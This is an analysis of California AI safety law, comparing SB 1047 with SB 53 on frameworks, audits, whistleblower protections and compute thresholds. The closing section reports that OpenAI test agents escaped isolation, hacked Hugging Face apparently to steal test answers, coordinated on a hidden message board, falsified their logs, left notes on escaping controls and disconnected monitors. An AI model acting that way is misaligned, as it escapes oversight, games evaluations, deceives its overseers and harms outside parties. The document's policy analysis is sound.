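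A year after Newsom signed SB 53, however, the report still lists how detailed companies' frameworks must be among the choices California has to make. The amended SB 1047 would have set a standard in statute by requiring protocols detailed enough for an outsider to check compliance "readily". Lawyers would have argued about what that standard meant, but the Attorney General could have enforced it from 2025.

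The report also recommends that California respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. SB 1047 would at least have made developers consider a version of this, because each protocol had to explain how the developer's tests dealt with the chance that someone would use the model to build another dangerous one. SB 53 requires companies to manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which may include this one, but it does not mention this risk specifically.

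Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047, was one of the report's advisers and now works at OpenAI. The contributors know the subject well, but some now have an interest in how California applies SB 53.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. The group expected enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

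The Attorney General's dealings with OpenAI support that view. His office subpoenaed the company at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office later alleged in a lawsuit that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI has yet to answer the lawsuit in court.

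The amended SB 1047 would have removed part of this difficulty by giving the Attorney General a right to unredacted protocols and audit reports. SB 53 makes companies keep for five years any passages they redact, but does not expressly let him demand them. Even under SB 1047, he would have needed a subpoena to get internal messages and most test records, which are what an investigator would want after an accident.

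### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, the safety plan that SB 53 now obliges OpenAI to follow. OpenAI was in effect saying that the model might be able to help cause significant damage through cyberattacks.

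The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking that plan (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The plan requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

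OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the wording in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex, where it wrote that the safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the opinions of its own experts, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

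The Midas Project disputed both parts of this defence. It argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less capable model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was trying to avoid admitting that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it in time.

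The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. It has since shown no public sign of acting on the complaint. It has said that it monitors the AI industry's compliance with California law in general. On 16 November it sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents.

That lawsuit also concerns broken promises. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53, but SB 53 may still be relevant because the state can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce other statutes. The attack involved experimental models, not the released GPT-5.3-Codex,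 and does not show who was right in February.

### Whether objective requirements would have changed the dispute

OpenAI's defence had two parts, and the amended bill would have affected them differently. The first was that the framework could reasonably mean what OpenAI said it meant. Under SB 53, ambiguity helps a company because the state has to prove that the company failed to comply with its framework. SB 1047, however, would have required a protocol to state its requirements objectively, so a company that called its own wording ambiguous would have come close to admitting a violation. If the bill had covered GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's lawyers would have had a good reason to clarify the sentence before the release.

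OpenAI could have worded its published protocol in its own favour, for example by stating that the safeguards applied only to models with both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy, and that a model had long-range autonomy only if it passed a particular test. Anyone could have checked compliance with that rule, but it would also have allowed OpenAI to release the model without those safeguards if the model failed the test.

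The argument would then have moved to the second part of OpenAI's defence, its evidence that the model lacked autonomy. An indirect test can be inaccurate even if its wording is objective. The dispute over the test's accuracy would have fallen under SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, which the protocol's protections had to satisfy. The Attorney General could have argued that a careful company would not leave out safeguards because of a test that it considered inconclusive. OpenAI could have answered that no better test existed and that it had consulted its own experts. A judge might have accepted either argument.

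The remedies would have differed too. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have sought an injunction ordering the safeguards and even suspending the model until they were in place, which would have done more for safety than SB 53's $1 million fine. But the state would have had to spend time and money on a disputed technical question, and there is no public evidence that it was willing to pursue even the simpler claim under SB 53.

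The episode shows that publication can work partly as its supporters hoped. Within days of a release, a small outside group compared a company's plan with its conduct, and the company had to explain itself in public. But the complaint did not prevent the release, because the information behind it came out at the same time as the model.

### How much companies' safety plans promised

Most of the leading developers had safety plans before any law required them. In SB 53's findings, the California Legislature described publishing these plans as an existing "industry best practice" but added that some companies' reporting was inconsistent and insufficient.

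*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. It used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether a company had defined the highest level of risk it would accept.

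Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice from any of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so companies could have promised much more using practices that already existed. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the best available practices would have earned 75%.

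Stelling and colleagues accept that a young field may do badly compared with industries that have decades of experience. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company's actual practices may be better or worse than its documents. A company whose framework scores 34% is therefore not necessarily twice as safe as one whose framework scores 17%.

The detailed findings are more useful for judging SB 1047, because many of them match a clause of the bill.

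| Weakness that Stelling and colleagues found | What the amended bill required |
|---|---|
| Companies said they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development | Requirements that an outsider could check, and detailed conditions for a full shutdown |
| The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was 0% | Senior staff responsible for making sure that employees followed the protocol |
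| No company scored 25% or more on defining how much risk it would accept | Nothing more precise than "unreasonable risk" |
| Most companies scored near zero on looking for previously unknown dangers | An assessment of whether the model could cause a critical harm, with no required method |
| Plans for keeping control of models described research that companies still had to do | Reasonable care, which could not require a method that nobody had invented |
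| Some companies had weakened their promises without a clear explanation | Dated records of revisions, but no published explanation |

The bill would therefore have helped most with vague wording and unclear responsibility, and much less with the hardest technical problems. Vague wording still matters, because Stelling and colleagues found that outsiders often could not tell from the frameworks what a company would do or whether it had kept its commitments. They also noted that it was legally unclear what would count as breaking a framework under SB 53. OpenAI and the Midas Project were arguing over that question two months later.

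A lawyer could also have used the study to show a court that a developer's protocol left out a commitment several of its rivals had made. Other groups make similar comparisons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), for example, graded companies on six subjects, including their safety frameworks.

### Whether a legal duty would have kept promises from weakening

One argument for expecting only a small gain is that twelve companies had published frameworks without an American law requiring it. They had also made promises at the Seoul summit. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for powerful AI models had to give regulators a framework, and SB 53 made publication compulsory in California from 2026 anyway. On this view, SB 1047 would mainly have imposed that duty a year earlier and slightly improved existing documents.

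Companies can withdraw voluntary promises, and Stelling and colleagues found that some had already weakened theirs. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* gives a commercial reason to expect further weakening: staying at the frontier takes huge amounts of money, and investors may not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company that cares about safety would feel this pressure, because losing its investors could leave it behind less careful rivals.

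SB 53 does little to counter such pressure, because it fines companies for breaking their promises but sets almost no minimum for what they must promise. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law requires little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it. A cautious lawyer might conclude from the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute that OpenAI's mistake was to promise too much, and advise clients to make fewer and looser commitments, which would reduce their risk of being fined without making their models safer.

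The amended SB 1047 would have made it legally riskier for developers to weaken their protocols. A revised protocol would still have had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care, and the yearly review would have had to account for industry best practices. Suppose a company promised to keep a model offline until outside experts had tested whether it could help with biological weapons, then dropped the promise to match a rival's launch date. If someone later used the model in an attack, the Attorney General could have obtained both versions of the protocol and asked the company to explain the change. That prospect would have strengthened the position of employees who wanted to keep the promise.

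This is the best reason to think that SB 1047's protocols would have constrained developers more than SB 53's frameworks do. It applies mainly to a company that already has a decent plan and is tempted to abandon part of it. A company that had never made a particular commitment would have had less to explain, although its plan could still have looked poor beside its rivals'. Companies could also have lowered the industry norm together. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks already measured risk relative to what competitors were doing, which makes this easier.

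The bill's timetable was also a weakness, because it gave developers 30 days to publish a material change to their protocols. SB 53 allows the same delay. A company could therefore have removed a safeguard, released its model the next day and told the public about the change almost a month later. SB 1047 would still have prohibited the release if the model carried an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the people most likely to object might not have known about the change during those 30 days.

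## What the audits and whistleblower protections would have added

The amended bill would have required yearly audits and protected a wide range of people who raised concerns. An auditor or an employee might have noticed that a company had dropped a safeguard well before the company had to tell the public, and could also have known things that the published protocol left out. SB 53 requires no audits and gives special protection to far fewer people.

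### What an auditor would have examined

Section 22603(e) of the California Legislature's enrolled text required the yearly auditor to check compliance with all of section 22603, including whether the company had followed its published protocol, its cybersecurity, its ability to shut a model down, and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An auditor who took this duty literally would have had to decide whether the model was too dangerous to release, though a more cautious one might have confirmed only that the company had considered the question and recorded its tests.

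The company had to give the auditor any unredacted material needed for the work. The auditor's report had to include:

- a detailed assessment of what the company had done to comply;
- any violations the auditor found, with recommendations for improving compliance;
- a detailed assessment of the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority;
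- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The company then had to publish the report with redactions.

An audit could have helped with disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's safety plan only with what OpenAI had made public. An auditor could have read the internal records and reported whether the disputed safeguards were in place. A yearly audit would probably have come too late to affect the release, but the Attorney General would have had an independent account of what happened without needing a subpoena, and OpenAI would have known in advance that an outsider would read its records.

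### Limits and drafting errors

The bill did not require developers to follow an auditor's recommendations. A company could have published a critical report and changed nothing, although this would have been risky if the auditor had found a violation. The Attorney General could have used the report to seek an injunction, and after a disaster a court would have seen that the company had ignored a warning. Companies could more easily have ignored recommendations that went beyond the law's requirements.

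A company that skipped the audit would usually have risked an injunction but no fine. The bill also set no deadline for publishing the audit report. It required developers to hire an auditor annually from January 2026, so a company could arguably have waited until December 2026 to hire one and published nothing until well into 2027.

The first audits might have been poor, since companies could have had them done before GovOps issued its binding rules. Until then, the bill required auditors to be independent and to follow "best practices for auditors", but it defined neither requirement. So a company could have chosen an auditor that hoped to win other work from it.

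Auditors would also have had few established practices to follow. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection chose 2030 as the start date for SB 53's proposed audits to give a "nascent industry" time to grow, and SB 1047 would have started them four years earlier. Business groups opposing another audit bill called the field "virtually non-existent", according to the committee's *SB 813* (2026). These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but the committee largely agreed with them that California kept failing to require audits because nobody had settled who was qualified to audit an AI company or what standards to apply.

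Besides citing the wrong paragraph in the clause on auditors' fines, the drafters appear to have made two other mistakes:

- Section 22603(e)(2) told auditors to follow GovOps's regulations under subdivision (d) of another section. That subdivision covers computing thresholds, and the audit rules are in subdivision (e).
- Section 22606(a)(3), the clause on fines, capped the fine for a first violation at $50,000, but only for breaches of section 22604, which applies to operators of computing clusters. It gave no figure for an auditor's first violation.

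The reference to the wrong subdivision would probably have done little damage, because the rules in subdivision (e) are expressly binding on these audits. The missing figure is more serious, because an auditor could have argued that the law set no fine for a first offence. A judge might still have applied the $50,000 cap or allowed a fine of up to $10 million, the ceiling for related violations.

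Even a clear $50,000 fine would have been small compared with the value of a large audit contract. An auditor would have had more to fear from losing its reputation, but only if it expected someone to discover the lie.

### The audit laws of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and honesty. AB 1405 also requires GovOps to set up a register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may audit the controls and systems a company needs to comply with state law.

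These laws regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. In July, the Assembly committee analysing SB 813 found that California had never enacted a requirement for independent AI audits. Early versions of SB 53 and of bills on health care and companion chatbots had included one, but their current or final versions did not.

SB 1047 had the opposite problem, since it would have required audits before the state had decided who could perform them. The two bills would have worked well together. SB 1047's audits concerned compliance with state law, so AB 1405 would probably have covered them, and from 2029 a company could not have used an unregistered auditor. Currently, a developer that expects an unfavourable result can avoid it by not commissioning the audit.

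The July version of SB 813 would also have created two kinds of standard. A system would meet the minimum standard if it complied with the law, and the advanced standard if it went well beyond that and reflected the best emerging practice. The advanced standard would have been useful to an SB 1047 auditor, because reasonable care depends partly on what good companies do. But SB 813 expressly barred treating failure to meet a standard as enough by itself to create liability.

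Illinois went further than California in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers. According to the Assembly committee, the law applies to large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it covers much the same companies as SB 53. This reduces what SB 1047's audits would add today. SB 1047 would still have required audits sooner. Its auditors would also have checked compliance with stricter duties, since the Illinois requirements are largely copied from SB 53.

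The Illinois law is better in other respects. The auditor must describe how it carried out the audit, what information it reviewed and how it handled conflicts of interest. SB 1047 did not list any of these among the report's required contents. However, Illinois companies need to publish only a high-level summary of the report, while SB 1047 required companies to publish the report itself, with redactions.

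### Evaluators that companies have invited in

Some developers now give outsiders more access than SB 1047 would have guaranteed its auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given the six evaluators workspace, equipment and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

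OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

The table compares the audits in the two laws with METR's arrangement at Anthropic.

| | Amended SB 1047 | Illinois law | METR at Anthropic |
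|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing |
| Main question | Whether the company met its legal duties, including reasonable care | Whether the company substantially complied with the law | How risky the company's models and practices are |
| Access | Unredacted material needed for the audit | All material reasonably necessary for the audit | Similar to an employee's |
| Published result | Redacted report | High-level summary | METR's own findings, with some redactions |
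| State access | Full report on request | Audit reports | None required |
| Can the company end it? | No | No | Yes |

An evaluator who works inside a company can learn things that a yearly auditor would miss. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release, and talk directly to employees. They might therefore object before a release, when an objection is still useful. SB 1047 did not rule out this kind of audit, but a company could have satisfied the bill with a much shorter visit.

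METR's earlier work shows that invited reviewers can be critical. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that its models might automate AI research. METR had seen nonpublic material and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. It expected Anthropic to change the public version. No law required this correction, which is the sort that defenders of SB 1047 hoped for.

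A later case shows why access to unredacted documents matters. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

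Readers of the public version could not have known how close Anthropic was to the threshold. METR could report this, but readers could not check most of its evidence, which was redacted. A year earlier, METR (2025) had found the redactions in a different Anthropic report justified on balance. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have read an auditor's full report and judged whether the company's redactions were lawful.

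A legal duty to be audited would also have bound companies that had not invited outside evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to let evaluators in, and they are probably not the companies that most need an outside check. Under the bill, a company could not have ended the audits after a bad report or narrowed their scope to avoid an awkward subject. In a June 2026 policy proposal quoted by the Assembly committee, Anthropic itself asked the government to require independent evaluation. Under that proposal, evaluators would see an unredacted risk report and comment publicly on whether the company's redactions were appropriate. SB 1047 did not require its auditors to do that.

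The bill might also have created a market for auditors earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic and Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. If several developers had needed an auditor from January 2026, testing groups and consultancies would have had a reason to hire and train people during 2025. But a rush to meet the deadline could have favoured consultants who knew how to write a compliance report but knew little about frontier models.

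### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) argued that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the shared research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compared this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

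SB 1047 would have answered the complaint about authority, since Anthropic could not have abolished a legal duty. How well it addressed the complaint about independence would have depended on GovOps's rules. Strict rules might have excluded many of the people who understood frontier models best, because many of them have worked with the companies or have friends there. In autumn 2026, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) still found many open questions about evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

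Auditors have another conflict of interest when the developer they audit pays them. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. SB 1047 had the same flaw because it required each developer to retain its own auditor.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this flaw can ruin an audit system. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied 473 industrial plants that had to commission yearly pollution audits (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Normally each plant chose and paid its auditor. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second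 year, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the normal system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. Their more honest audits also led the plants to reduce their pollution.

This is better evidence than most on audits, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the plants already differed. The result is discouraging for SB 1047, whose audits resembled the normal system. GovOps could have restricted conflicts of interest and perhaps required auditors to disclose their fees, but it could hardly have assigned auditors and paid them from a central fund when the statute required developers to hire their own. The repeat measurements would also have been hard to copy. A second inspector can take another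 sample from a chimney, but two competent experts might honestly disagree about whether a model poses an unreasonable risk.

Some of the audit would have covered facts an auditor can check, such as whether a company ran a promised test, restricted access to its model weights or put a named executive in charge. False answers on these points would have been easier to expose, especially if employees who knew the truth could safely report it.

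### What section 22607 protected

California already protects employees who tell a government agency that their employer has broken the law. Section 22607 of the amended bill went further. It prohibited a developer of a covered model, and its contractors, from stopping or punishing an employee who took either of two concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner:

- that the developer was violating its safety duties under section 22603;
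- that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

The employee would have needed reasonable cause for the belief but would not have had to be right. This matters because the people who first notice a dangerous ability may have only a few worrying test results. They would not have had to work out whether the company's precautions were legally adequate before seeking help.

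The second protection expressly included models below the bill's thresholds, which partly met Newsom's complaint about small models. If an employee of a large developer found that a small, specialised model could help people make a biological weapon, they could have reported it. The drafting was careless, because the bill defined critical harm as harm from a covered model or a derivative of one, so on a literal reading a smaller model could never pose a risk of it. A judge would probably have rejected that reading, since it would have made the words about smaller models pointless. But workers at a company that made only small models would have had no protection under section 22607.

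The bill defined "employee" broadly enough to include corporate officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who helped assess or manage the risk of critical harm. This would probably have protected the many people who test models for dangerous abilities while working for outside organisations. An evaluator from an organisation such as METR could then have taken an alarming finding to the Attorney General, even if the developer had the right to redact it from a public report. Neither Anthropic's arrangement nor OpenAI's is known to guarantee this.

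The bill would also have required developers to provide an internal channel through which employees and contractors' staff could raise concerns anonymously. The company would have had to update the person who raised a concern every month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it would have had to share the reports and its responses with officers and directors not implicated in the complaint. A manager who suppressed a warning would therefore have run some risk that the board would see it. The company would also have had to keep these records for seven years, and they would have been valuable evidence in a lawsuit after a disaster.

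The Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner could have published a complaint, or given it to the Governor, if they thought this served the public interest. They would first have had to remove confidential or dangerous information. This power would have partly made up for the lack of technical staff in the Attorney General's office, because officials who could not tell whether a warning was serious could have published a summary and let outside experts respond. However, the bill did not require officials to investigate or answer a complaint, so a complaint might have led to no action.

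The penalties were modest. The Labor Code's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per employee per violation, which is trivial for a large AI company. The employee could also have asked a court for a temporary order, such as one to keep their job during the case, which would often have mattered more than the fine. A company that failed to set up the anonymous channel would usually have faced only an injunction.

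Section 22607 also did not mention former employees, though it prohibited companies from using terms of employment to prevent disclosures. Saunders and Kokotajlo, for example, had resigned from OpenAI before they spoke out. A court told to read the act liberally might have included former employees. The section did not protect anyone who went to a journalist rather than the state.

### SB 53's narrower protections

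SB 53 kept much of this design but applied it to fewer people.

| | Amended SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Dangers they can report | An unreasonable risk of critical harm from any model | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk |
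| Who can receive the report | The Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | The Attorney General, federal authorities, and some managers and colleagues |
| Anonymous internal channel | Open to employees and to contractors' staff working on covered models | Open to protected employees of the largest developers |
| What the state can publish | The complaint or a summary, with redactions | A yearly anonymous summary of reports, from 2027 |

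SB 53 is broader in one respect, because it protects reports to federal authorities and to managers with the power to investigate. SB 1047 listed neither as protected recipients, though it offered a separate internal channel and other state laws might have helped. The difference matters because many employees would rather go to a manager first, and some dangers are a matter for national security officials.

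The limit on who is protected has drawn the most criticism. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The July 2025 draft, for example, would have stopped developers from silencing outside organisations that help them assess catastrophic risks.

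Suppose an engineer who builds training software notices that a model has been disabling its own monitoring. SB 1047 would have protected the engineer for reporting the danger to the Attorney General, even without any sign that the company had broken a rule. SB 53's whistleblower protection might not apply, because a different team is responsible for safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer if the company appeared to have broken a rule. But SB 53 sets few rules about how safe a model must be, so an employee is more likely to find conduct that is dangerous but legal, and the general law offers little protection for reporting it.

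The difference in whistleblower protection is limited, because SB 53 protects employees who test models for catastrophic risks, and testers are the people most likely to find those risks. SB 1047 would also have protected colleagues who came across a problem by accident, and outside testers, who may feel freer to object because their careers don't depend on the company.

### How often auditors and employees expose wrongdoing

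Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees may have been more useful than auditors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They started from shareholder lawsuits, excluded those that were dismissed or settled cheaply, and searched news reports and legal records to find who had first exposed each fraud.

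Of the frauds that the companies' own management didn't reveal, employees exposed about 17%, journalists and industry-specific regulators about 13% each, auditors about 10%, and the federal securities regulator about 7%. No single group caught most of the cases, which supports having several kinds of check. Auditors exposed fewer frauds than employees did, even though auditors had privileged access to the companies' accounts and most employees had no formal duty to look for fraud.

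These figures show who revealed frauds, not how many frauds the prospect of an audit prevented, so they may understate the value of auditors. They also include only frauds that somebody discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a later study by the same researchers, used the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to estimate that only about a third of frauds are normally detected. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny, which exposed old frauds. If AI audits were no better at detecting problems, a clean report would be weak evidence that a company had nothing to hide.

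Fraud is only loosely comparable to AI risk, because it leaves financial records and breaks well-established rules, while whether a new model poses an unreasonable risk is a matter of judgement. An AI auditor might therefore find it even harder to prove a violation than an accountant does. Employees would also have had difficulty proving one, but section 22607 required only reasonable cause, and they would have seen the model and the internal arguments about it every day.

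The 2010 study also found that, of the employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many of them worked in places where retaliation was already illegal, so another ban might have had a limited effect. SB 1047's anonymous channel could have helped more, provided that the company could not guess who had complained, but companies often could guess when the research team was small.

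Financial rewards seem to have made a bigger difference. American law gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and employees exposed 41% of the frauds there, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, so the rewards might not explain the whole gap.

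SB 1047 offered whistleblowers no reward. AI companies also pay many employees partly in shares, so an employee whose warning delays a valuable release may lose a lot of money even if nobody retaliates. Some people will speak out anyway, as Saunders and Kokotajlo did despite OpenAI's threat to departing employees' equity. The bill would have made it safer for such people to go to the state, but their colleagues would still have had strong financial reasons to stay quiet.

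## Whether the bill would have reached the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026

The amended bill would have let employees report danger from any AI model, but almost every other duty it placed on developers applied only to covered models. By the end of 2026, it was clear that some of the most capable models on sale would not have been covered.

### Models above and below the line

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the computing behind Claude. backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, noted a clarification that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in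 which a model practises tasks and receives scores. No reading of the bill would therefore cover those models.

Anthropic's largest models probably crossed the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thought that Mythos and Fable, the company's most powerful models, used more than that, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. He tentatively put Fable 5 at 3 × 10^26 and placed Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses, but if they are roughly right, Anthropic would have needed a safety protocol and yearly audits for its largest models, but not for other very capable models it sold.

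Other developers have published little about their training compute. Public estimates suggest that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with roughly 5 × 10^26 operations, though these estimates may be too high, as they were for Claude. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 operations for the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, well short of the threshold. The Chinese developer DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at under $6 million. The bill would therefore have missed the Meta and DeepSeek models, whose safeguards are among the easiest to remove because anyone can download them.

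A model also had to cost more than $100 million to train, and this test becomes harder to meet as computing gets cheaper. The table uses Jack Clark's two 2024 estimates of the cost of 10^26 operations and includes a hypothetical case in which the lower price halves. It leaves out the bill's adjustment for inflation.

| Cost of 10^26 operations | Smallest training run that costs $100 million | Effect if GovOps halved the operations threshold |
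|---|---|---|
| $110 million | 0.9 × 10^26 | Adds runs between 0.9 and 1.0 × 10^26 |
| $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | None |
| $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 | None |

GovOps's power to lower the operations threshold from 2027 would thus have had almost no effect. Once 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, any new model trained with fewer operations would also fall below the cost threshold, which only the legislature could change. At $35 million per 10^26 operations, even Nesov's figure for Fable 5 gives a training cost of $105 million, just above that threshold.

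Better training methods would have widened the gap. Nesov guessed that the methods available in 2026 make each operation about three times as productive, which would let a company match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations. At Clark's lower price, that would cost $70 million. If a model as strong as Fable 5 is dangerous, the bill would have covered the first company to build one but not a company that matched its abilities a year later.

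The definition was also unclear about which operations to count. When European legislators drafted their AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90–99% of the computing, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Developers now rely much more on later stages. If a company used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total would exceed the threshold. But the company could have argued that the second stage was fine-tuning, which the bill counted only when it started from a model that already qualified. A court told to read the act liberally would probably have added the two figures. SB 53 avoids this dispute by expressly including later training.

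SB 53 has no cost test for models, but it uses the same operations threshold as SB 1047, so it excludes the same Claude models. The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

Neither the department nor GovOps could have switched to a different kind of measure on its own. In late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pacing AI development partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that pretraining loss would miss abilities a model acquires later through reinforcement learning.

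### What happened at Hugging Face

In June and July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could perform cyberattacks. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that around 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were secretly using inside OpenAI's systems. About 700 joined the attack. Agents also falsified parts of their own activity logs.

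The Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts from fourteen other states wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. Drawing on press reports and the companies' own accounts, they said OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents only after Hugging Face detected it and told the FBI. They also listed earlier warning signs: one agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's controls, and some tests had ended with monitoring systems disconnected.

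Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which administers California's reporting law, SB 53, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law requires a report of a developer losing control of a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also requires one when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

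Wiener told Mission Local, "I believe this incident would have been covered by SB 1047". He said the bill could be triggered in several ways, but the article does not report which clauses he had in mind, and whether the incident would have been covered depends on the clause.

### Whether the agents ran on a covered model

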